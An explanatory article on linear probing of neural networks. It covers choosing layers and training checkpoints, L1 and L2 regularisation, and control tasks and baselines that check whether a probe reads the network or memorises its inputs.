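# Choosing layers and training checkpoints for linear probing of neural networks

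## What does a linear probe measure, and what has to be chosen before training one?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity predicts some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the presence of a lion in a photograph. The property is called a concept, and the researcher's labels define it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), language researchers used such classifiers as early as 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave them their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. A probe's result depends on which part of the network the researcher probes and how far the network has been trained.

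### Layers, activations and checkpoints

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector of numbers, transforms it using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. The vector that an input produces at some point in the network is called the activation at that point. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each token at each layer.

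Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both as reading from and adding to a running sum, the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer removes it, so a probe at layer 20 may pick up something that layer 5 computed.

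The residual stream is now the usual place to probe, but there are other options. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, record eight outputs in each layer: two normalisation steps, the attention module, the two linear maps of the feedforward network, the non-linear step between those maps, and the residual stream after attention and again after the feedforward network. It is easy to record the wrong output. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, explains that in vLLM, a program for serving models, the layers of Llama-type models return two vectors. Code that keeps only the first records the feedforward output instead of the residual stream.

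To compare networks of different sizes, researchers give a layer's position as relative depth, a percentage of the way through the network. Odonnat and colleagues number layers from zero and round down, so the layer 60% of the way through a 36-layer network is layer 21.

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The same sentence produces different activations at different checkpoints, and at step 0 the activations come from random weights.

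### The probe and its score

Write h for an activation with d numbers. For a concept with K possible labels, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of K × d weights, b is a list of K offsets, and softmax turns the K resulting scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their total. Fitting means finding the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct label. If the concept is a quantity, such as a date or a position, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = w·h + b. It minimises the squared error, and researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in y that the prediction accounts for.

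Fitting the probe changes only W and b. The network's weights stay frozen, because updating them would change the activations the probe is meant to measure. Freezing also saves compute, since the researcher can run the network once over the data, store the activations and fit the probe from disk. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images a second when they ran one large image network, and 6,000 a second when they read stored activations.

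Suppose a researcher has 2,000 online comments, each labelled toxic or not. The researcher runs every comment through GPT-2 and saves the residual stream at a chosen layer. The researcher then uses a random 70% of the comments to fit the probe, 15% to decide when to stop fitting, and the remaining 300 comments to score it. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Suppose the researcher repeats this at five layers and gets scores between 0.82 and 0.85. With 300 comments split about equally between the two labels, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Toxicity would be clearly decodable at all five layers, but the scores would be too close to give much reason to call any one layer the best.

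The score has to come from held-out comments because linear separability and linear decodability are different properties. A set of points is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the two labels without error. Separability describes only those points, and in high dimensions it is easy to satisfy. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token. In that space, a flat boundary can divide any 769 points in general position, whatever their labels, and a classical counting argument shows that even 1,400 points labeled by coin toss are almost certain to be separable. A perfect score on the comments used for fitting would therefore be almost meaningless. A concept is linearly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples better than a stated baseline, which is possible even when the points are not separable, as with an AUROC of 0.85. Much of the literature, including Alain and Bengio, uses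 "linear separability" to mean a graded, held-out score.

Before training a probe, the researcher must also decide which activations to use. A sentence yields one activation per token, so the choice is to pick one token, often the last, or average over all of them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) averaged the activations of all the words when probing for sentence sentiment, and used a separate vector for each word when probing for parts of speech.

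The choice of labels matters as much as the location probed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a network was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at a middle layer rose to 99%. The results from the first set of labels alone would have suggested that the network does not encode the board linearly.

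### Why deeper layers can score higher

Probe scores often rise with depth, as they did in the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied. At first sight this looks impossible. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A layer sees the input only through the layer before it. So no layer can hold more information about the lion than the previous layer did, and none can hold more than the photograph.

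Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into an objection to probing itself. They assumed that a language model never gives two different sentences the same activations. It follows that the activations of BERT, a widely used language model, contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does. In their view, a probe estimates mutual information, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. They also suggested that linguistic probing may not be well grounded.

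*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved Pimentel and colleagues' assumption for decoder-only transformers, the GPT-like models that predict each token from the ones before it. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same last-token activation, either at the start or after any finite number of training steps. The paper also reports some five billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts, with no collision at any layer of the models tested. It leaves vision transformers as an open problem. For these language models, then, mutual information with the input is the same at every layer and every checkpoint, even with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but it cannot help anyone choose a layer.

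What does change from layer to layer is how easily a limited predictor can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this exact. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, and define

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

Here H_V(y | h) is the lowest average of −log p(y) that any member of V can reach when given h, and H_V(y) is the lowest without h. If V contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with fixed Gaussian noise, the difference is R² up to a scaling factor. Unlike mutual information, this difference can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same information as its plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message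 greatly increases the information that reader can use, although the mutual information stays the same.

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when they are equal. The pair determines the concept, so the mutual information is one bit. But the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy assigns 50% to every case, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer outputs only the product ab, a linear probe on it recovers the whole bit. The probe's score rises even though the layer has lost information about the input, namely the individual signs of a and b.

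Hewitt and colleagues concluded that a probe fitted with cross-entropy estimates usable information, and that the goal was never to estimate mutual information. For a yes-or-no concept with evenly split labels, the uncertainty before using the network's representation is one bit, so a linear probe with a held-out loss of 0.4 bits gives an estimate of about 0.6 bits of linearly usable information. On this account, restricting the probe to be linear amounts to a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes the concept.

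A low probe score does not show that a layer lacks the information. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that final layers were rarely the best place to decode psycholinguistic features of words. The features had become harder for a linear probe to decode, but the paper rightly warns against concluding that the information was lost. A high score also does not show that the network uses the concept, because probing measures whether information is available and not whether it is used causally, a standard distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) also draws.

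### Two meanings of "epoch"

An epoch is one full pass over a training set, and a probing experiment has two training sets. The network is trained on images or text, and each later checkpoint is in effect a different network. The probe is trained on activations stored from one checkpoint. More epochs of probe training change only W and b, which at first move closer to the best fit and may later start to fit chance patterns in the training data.

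Alain and Bengio report durations for both network training and probe training. They probed the image network Inception v3 after it had trained for 308,230 batches, or about two weeks. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, they decided when to stop training each probe by checking it against 10,000 validation images. A statement such as "accuracy peaked at epoch 12" could mean that the concept was most decodable after the network's twelfth pass through its training data, or only that the probe began to overfit after its own twelfth pass. Studies of language models mostly avoid this confusion by numbering checkpoints in training steps.

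Alain and Bengio's method allows probes to train alongside the network, on the assumption that each probe is always at its optimum. A probe that has had only a few hundred updates is far from its optimum, so any improvement in its performance partly reflects its own learning rather than changes in the network. Fitting a new probe to stored activations from each saved checkpoint avoids this problem.

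### Four questions and a grid

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once the researcher has specified the model, the location, the concept and the data. If the concept and data are fixed, the remaining choices form a grid of layers and checkpoints, where each cell is a probe trained from scratch. A network with 36 layers and 20 saved checkpoints has 720 cells, or 5,760 if the researcher also tries eight modules per layer. Few researchers need to train all of these probes, and which ones they need depends on their research question.

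| Question | Layers | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept decodable anywhere? | All, or a spread over the whole depth | The finished network |
| Where is it most decodable? | All, with the same data and fitting procedure | One, held fixed |
| When did it become decodable? | One or a few, fixed beforehand, or all | Many, starting at step 0 |
| Which layer gives the best detector? | Every layer that the detector could read in use | The exact version in use |

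A researcher can answer yes to the "anywhere" question with one cell that clearly beats its baseline, after accounting for having searched many cells. Answering no requires testing every layer, and even then the result applies only to linear readouts.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) probed four concepts at every layer of two fully trained language models. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, truthfulness was strongest in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment consolidated in later layers. A study of a single layer would have ranked the concepts differently depending on the layer chosen.

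Finding out when a concept becomes decodable requires probing one layer at many checkpoints, rather than many layers at one checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this with a middle layer of Pythia, a family of open language models released with their training history. The concept was a six-way association set up in the prompt. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the score rose at each successive checkpoint, but in the two smallest models it stayed flat and ended at or below chance. Probing one layer cannot show whether the association was decodable at another depth in those small models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked 12 tasks across both layers and Pythia checkpoints, with the step number roughly doubling from one checkpoint to the next.

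Dating when a property appears during training also requires a rule for what counts as appearing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) defines the onset as the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label) reaches at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value at step 0, and stays there for the next two checkpoints. The paper probed a model's output weights, not its activations, but the same rule can be used for activations. A rule like this works only if the checkpoints include step 0 and are close together where the change happens.

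Probes began as a diagnostic, and developers have since adapted them into detectors that monitor a model for misuse or deception (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A detector runs on only one version of the network, so earlier checkpoints don't matter, and the layer should be chosen by how well the probe performs on data like those it will meet in use. Some choices can be made before training. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used probes to predict whether a 36-layer Qwen model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any. It read one vector of 2,560 numbers at the last token of the prompt, and only from layers 29 to 36, on the ground that high-level properties generally become more separable with depth. That shortcut is defensible if the detector only has to work well enough, but it leaves open whether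 one of the 28 lower layers would have worked better.

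## How should the probe be fitted and regularised?

A probe's score at each layer and checkpoint depends partly on how the researcher fitted it. With thousands of dimensions and often only a few thousand labelled examples, the probe can easily reach a perfect training score, so the researcher needs to limit its weights.

### How many points a flat boundary can separate

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the exact count behind the earlier GPT-2 example. Take N points and a boundary with D adjustable weights, and assume general position, which means that every set of D points is linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to give the points two labels. A flat boundary through the origin can produce

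C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)]

of them. A bias, which lets the boundary move off the origin, counts as one extra dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift can put the new point on either side, so one old labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one free weight, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, D−1). This gives C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1), and repeating this step gives the sum. For points on a plane, with a bias, D is 3, and the formula gives all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are those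 where opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, as in the earlier example where the concept was present when a and b were equal.

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so D is 4,097 with a bias. For points in general position, every labelling of up to 4,097 points is separable, as are exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The separable share falls abruptly around 8,194, from more than 99.999% of labellings at 7,800 points to less than 0.001% at 8,600.

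Cover also calculated the probability that two boundaries can both separate the training data perfectly but label a new point differently. For random labels that happen to be separable, this probability is C(N, D−1)/C(N, D). With 4,097 weights, it is about 98% at 8,194 training points and about 50% at 12,291. Real concepts are easier because examples with the same label tend to cluster, which Cover's calculation doesn't account for. When many boundaries fit the training data equally well, regularisation is one way to choose among them.

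### Why the weights grow without limit

With labels y = ±1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))). If w and b separate the training data, y(w·h + b) is positive for every example, and multiplying w and b by any number above one lowers every loss, so no finite weights minimise the total.

Suppose y(w·h + b) is 0.5 for a training example and −0.5 for a held-out example that the probe gets wrong. The cross-entropy losses are 0.47 and 0.97. Multiplying w and b by ten changes them to 0.007 and 5.0, because the probe is now very confident even where it is wrong. It still ranks the examples in the same order, so its AUROC is the same, but its held-out cross-entropy is much worse, and so is any estimate of usable information based on it.

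*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that under gradient descent, the length of the weight vector tends to infinity while its direction converges to that of the widest-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction.

The widest margin can be a poor choice. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied data with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as examples. They proved that the expected loss on new data goes to infinity if gradient descent runs to convergence. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the classification error also rose once the model fitted all its training data. So an unpenalised probe can end up with a worse direction as well as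 overconfident predictions.

### L2 and L1 penalties

The usual remedy is to add the size of the weights to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the L2 and L1 objectives are

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where λ sets the strength and the bias usually goes free. Either penalty gives the weights a finite optimum even on separable data.

L1 and L2 penalties distribute weight across dimensions differently. If two dimensions have identical values, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. The L2 penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so L2 spreads weight over correlated dimensions. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so L1 favours neither. However, L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, which L2 rarely does, because L1's pull towards zero stays constant as a weight shrinks.

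L1 therefore suits a concept that depends on a few individual dimensions. We have little reason to expect this in the residual stream, where a concept's direction need not line up with any single dimension. Rotating all the activations would rotate the best L2 probe with them and leave its score unchanged, while the L1 probe's score could change. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used L2 as its main penalty and tuned it on a development set. Researchers use L1 on dense activations when they want a short list of dimensions, as in the sparse probes of the chess network AlphaZero. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) used L1 in a regression that predicts changes of state from a robot-control model's activations.

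Software often expresses the penalty strength as C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) gives its objective as the average loss plus (1/2C) times the squared weights, with C = 1. But scikit-learn, the Python library the paper used, applies C to the summed loss. This makes λ, in the notation above, equal to 1/(2CN), so doubling the dataset at the same C halves the penalty. The penalties may therefore differ greatly between two studies that both report C = 1.

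### One penalty is not equally strict at every layer

If one layer's activations are exactly eight times another's, the concept is equally decodable from both. But a probe on the larger activations can make the same predictions with weights one-eighth the size, so its L2 penalty is 64 times smaller. Using the same λ for both layers therefore regularises the probe on the smaller activations 64 times as strongly.

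Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured activations about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason for such growth. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the sum has a length of about √L after L layers, so a later layer must add a vector of similar length to change it much.

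With a large fixed λ, probes on early layers underfit, so the concept appears to emerge with depth when only the scale of the activations has changed. A small fixed λ makes probes on late layers overfit first, which can hide a real improvement. Reblitz-Richardson found the same problem when adding random noise to the activations, instead of a penalty, until probe accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate about 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but rescaling each layer reduced the ratio to about 2.

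Large differences between layers can show up even when the penalty is poorly chosen. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) probed TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on 45 datasets with C set to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Accuracy rose by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 at every setting. At any layer, the average accuracy at C = 1 was within 0.012 of the averages at 0.1 and 10. The choice of penalty therefore did not cause the jump between layers 8 and 9, but it could account for a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring layers.

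### Centring, standardising and tuning

Centring subtracts each dimension's mean. If the probe has an unpenalised bias, centring leaves the optimal probe's predictions unchanged and mainly helps the optimiser. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardised each layer separately because the variances differed substantially between layers. Standardising does not alter linear separability, as they point out, but it does change which boundary a penalised probe learns.

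Dimensions within a layer also vary in spread. A dimension with a small spread needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty limits the probe's use of it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardised the 2,560 dimensions of its model's residual stream for this reason, and saved the means and standard deviations with each probe for use on other datasets. However, standardising also amplifies dimensions that contain only faint noise. Dividing the whole layer by a single number, its root-mean-square activation, corrects the difference in scale between layers while preserving the proportions within each one.

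Some researchers instead scale every activation to length 1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that this barely reduced probe accuracy, and that probes given only the lengths performed near chance. So for the concepts it tested, the growth in activation size carried little information useful to a probe.

The means and standard deviations used for scaling must come from the training data alone. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) recomputed them in each cross-validation fold so that no test example influenced them.

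It is better to tune λ separately at each layer and checkpoint, over the same wide grid, because even after rescaling, layers differ in how their dimensions correlate and in how noisy the concept is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. With more than 128 examples they held out 20% for validation, with 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12 they left out two examples at a time. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, searched seven values and broke ties in favour of the stronger penalty. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the grid is too narrow. The final score should come from a third set of examples that were not used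 to fit the probe or choose λ.

### Logistic regression, support vector machines and class means

A linear support vector machine (SVM) replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)), which is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Only the remaining examples, the support vectors, determine the boundary. The difference-of-means probe involves no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation of one class minus that of the other, w = μ₁ − μ₀.

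When the L2 penalty λ is very strong, logistic regression points along μ₁ − μ₀, the direction used by the difference-of-means probe. As λ goes to zero on separable data, its direction approaches that of the widest-margin boundary, which the SVM also finds. Tuning λ therefore moves logistic regression between the other two probes.

A difference-of-means probe behaves like a logistic regression probe with the strongest possible L2 penalty. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) mistakenly treats it as unpenalised, and so takes a comparison of the two probes at the same layer to isolate whether the penalty helps. Refitting the logistic probe at several penalty strengths (λ) would isolate the penalty's effect.

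Difference of means does badly when the classes differ along a noisy dimension. Suppose each class is normally distributed in two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the class means differ by 2 in each dimension. Difference of means weights the dimensions equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.61. The best linear probe almost ignores the noisy dimension and reaches 0.92. Standardising would fix this example, but not one where the noise is correlated across dimensions.

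*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) compares all three probes on a vision transformer trained to tell individual gorillas apart. The probes predicted sex and age from each layer's token activations, averaged over each image into a vector of 768 numbers. They were tested on gorillas that neither the network nor the probes had seen in training.

| Probe | Training examples that determine the direction | Best held-out AUROC for sex |
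|---|---|---|
| L2 logistic regression | All, weighted by the probe's error on each | 0.91 |
| Linear SVM | Those near or beyond the boundary | Almost the same |
| Difference of means | All, equally within each class | 0.77 |

The optimised probes all reached a training AUROC of 1.00, so their near-tie is unsurprising. The gap to 0.77 suggests that the difference between the average male and the average female contains a lot of variation unrelated to sex.

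Nolting and colleagues also varied the strength of the L2 penalty. In the later half of the network, this changed held-out AUROC by only 0.008 on average, which is well within the sampling uncertainty for a test set with only 21 sex-labelled gorillas. Stronger penalties lowered AUROC in the earliest layers. The paper attributes this to sex already being weakly represented there, but smaller activations in those layers, if the network has them, would have the same effect.

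The sweep did change which training images made up the probe. With an L2 penalty, the best weights are a sum of the training activations,

w = (1/2λN) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where yᵢ is now 0 or 1 and pᵢ is the probe's predicted probability. Each image contributes in proportion to the probe's error on it. Under a very strong penalty all predictions stay close to the base rate and every image contributes. Under a weak one, the errors on easy images vanish and the direction depends on images near the boundary. Nolting and colleagues found that blackbacks, maturing males that can look like adult females, were about four times as common among the most influential images as in the training set. The AUROC barely depends on the penalty in the later layers, but a claim about which examples taught the probe should come with the λ that produced it.

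Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets and one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They fitted L2 logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. With up to 1,024 training examples, L2 logistic regression most often had the highest test score.

They mainly tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each ideally corresponding to a separate concept. They picked the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the classes and fitted L1 logistic regression to them. Adding these probes to the standard methods slightly lowered the average score, and the probes gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced.

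This does not show that L1 is worse than L2, because the input and the penalty changed together. The result also depended on which tokens each probe could use. The sparse probes outperformed the ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets when the sparse probes could use every token of the prompt and the ordinary probes could use only the last. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also pool over tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends fixing the model, layer, data split and tuning budget when comparing such methods.

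### Sample size, class balance and very wide layers

The number of examples a probe needs depends on the concept. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) had 39 to 60 examples per class in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, and left out supervised probes because they tended to overfit. Yet Nolting and colleagues separated the sexes well in middle and late layers using one image from each of 46 gorillas. With 768 dimensions and 46 images, the training score was uninformative, but the probe worked on new animals because the difference between the sexes was large compared with the noise. To check whether more data would help, a researcher can refit the probe on a quarter, half and all of the examples. If the held-out score is still rising, a low score may only mean that there are too few labels.

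A dataset's useful size is the number of independent examples it contains. Hundreds of photographs of one gorilla, for example, provide little information about gorillas in general. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* kept both answers to each question on the same side of the train-test split because the probe could otherwise exploit their shared wording.

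Unbalanced classes make accuracy misleading, because a probe that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate when 5% of examples are positive. AUROC avoids that problem but is noisier when one class is rare. In the earlier example with 300 test comments, the standard error would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.06 if only 15 were toxic. Giving the rare class more weight in the loss can help the fit, but the resulting probabilities no longer match the true base rate.

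Wrong labels are harder to handle, because they also corrupt the validation data used to choose λ. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements, and the vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier based on a single autoencoder entry matched the vote most often, followed by one based on 128 entries and then logistic regression on the full activation. The more flexible probes may have learned more of the labelling errors.

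Some image networks have layers too wide to probe directly. The first layers of Inception v3 output a few million numbers per image, and Alain and Bengio found that a single probe could take up gigabytes. They suggested keeping a fixed random subset of the numbers, or averaging each channel over the image. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, averaging reduces an early layer from 200,704 numbers to 256. Averaging discards position, so it would be a poor choice for a concept like "the animal is on the left". Later ResNet-50 layers have 2,048 channels, so after averaging, their probes can fit about eight times as many random labels as the early layer's probe. On a small dataset, it is fairer to reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions, using a random projection or principal components fitted without the test data.

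### Stopping the probe's training early

Stopping before convergence also keeps the weights small, and its effect loosely resembles that of an L2 penalty. Wu and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex losses, each stopping time has a matching L2 penalty. The two resulting sets of weights differ in length by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The paper's guarantees for early stopping assume an ideal stopping time that depends on the true weights. These are unknown in practice, so the researcher has to choose the stopping time on validation data.

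Training for a fixed number of epochs has the same flaw as using a fixed λ. If one layer's activations are eight times larger than another's, each step of plain gradient descent moves the probe's predictions 64 times as far, so the same 50 epochs amount to much more training on that layer.

Fitting the probe to convergence with an explicit penalty, tuned at each layer, is easier to defend than stopping early. Penalised logistic regression is a convex problem, and with L2 it has a single best set of weights, so the result does not depend on the learning rate or the starting point. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* used such probes to check earlier ones that had stopped early, and the findings it rechecked held up. Its baseline probe gave identical scores under every random seed because the inputs and the fitting procedure never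 changed. Repeating a converged fit therefore gives no error bar. Getting one requires resampling the data, for example by changing which animals, patients or questions are in the training set.

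## Which controls show that the probe reads the network?

A carefully fitted probe can score well on held-out examples for reasons that have little to do with what the network computed. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on, and most words nearly always take the same tag. A probe that can recognise the word "table" in an activation can memorise "noun" for it and be right in almost any new sentence, even if the network has only preserved the word's identity. Holding out sentences does not prevent this, because the same words appear in them.

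A more flexible probe can also learn to compute the concept rather than read it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) noted in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang address this problem by measuring how well the same probe can memorise labels. A control task has the same inputs and possible labels as the real task, but assigns a random label to each type of input. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word in the corpus, with each tag as likely as in the real data. Every occurrence of a word has the same tag, so if "table" is assigned "adverb", it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by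 recognising each word and memorising its tag. Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus whatever it gains by guessing the rest.

A second control covers dependency edges, where the probe has to pick out the word on which a given word grammatically depends. The possible answers vary with sentence length, so the control randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last.

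The measure they derive from this is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings, using about 40,000 training sentences of newspaper English. These are the part-of-speech results for the first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
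| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight table limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the gain on the real tags could easily come from memorising. The linear probe memorises less, but it still gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

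The results for dependency edges were less clear. The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random rules (93.0) than on the real edges (92.3), but the simpler bilinear probe scored only 89.0 on the real edges. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information.

They tried several ways of limiting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layers and adding an L2 penalty of the right strength both worked well. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not help reliably. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4 but raised the selectivity of the bilinear dependency probe from 6.6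 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech.

Regularisation does not automatically stop a probe from memorising a tag for each word. Researchers usually tune the penalty to close the gap between training and held-out scores, but a memorised word-to-tag table also works on held-out sentences with the same vocabulary, so they have no reason to penalise it.

### Why two layers can swap places

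Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe predicted part of speech more accurately from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

Subtracting gives control scores of 71.2% at the first layer and 65.2% at the second. The reversal occurs because the control score falls by 6.0 points between the layers, while the real score falls by only 0.6. A probe can identify words more easily at the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings. Since word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, the first layer's small lead in the real score may reflect better access to the words rather than a better representation of grammar.

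Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and it should be treated as one. A layer can become more selective just by making words harder to identify, without representing grammar any better. The reversal is also less general than they suggest. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but with the bilinear dependency probe the first layer had higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Ranking layers by selectivity alone would favor those that lose information about the input, so it is better to report the real and control scores side by side.

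Selectivity is even harder to compare between tasks. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, it was negative at every checkpoint for the length of a dependency and for a word's depth in the syntactic tree. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so a probe predicts the control task's random word labels better than the real ones. Negative selectivity here doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, and selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training. For the frequency statistics of short word sequences, selectivity was higher than the real score. The test set contained only sequences that were absent from the training set, so the control probe had nothing to memorise, and subtracting its negative R² raised selectivity. A control task can measure memorisation only if the same types of input appear in both the training and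 test sets.

### What the other baselines rule out

A control task deals with one alternative explanation. Other baselines deal with others, and most of them are cheaper.

| Baseline | What the researcher fits | What could explain a score near the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Real labels, from word embeddings, word counts or pixels | The concept was already easy to read from the input |
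| Surface features | Real labels, from a few simple quantities such as length or elapsed time | A shortcut that happens to go with the concept |
| Untrained network | Real labels, from the same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the input, without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | Labels permuted across examples, from the real activations | A leak between training and test data, or a wrong idea of chance |
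| Control task | One random label per type of input, from the real activations | Memorisation of input types |
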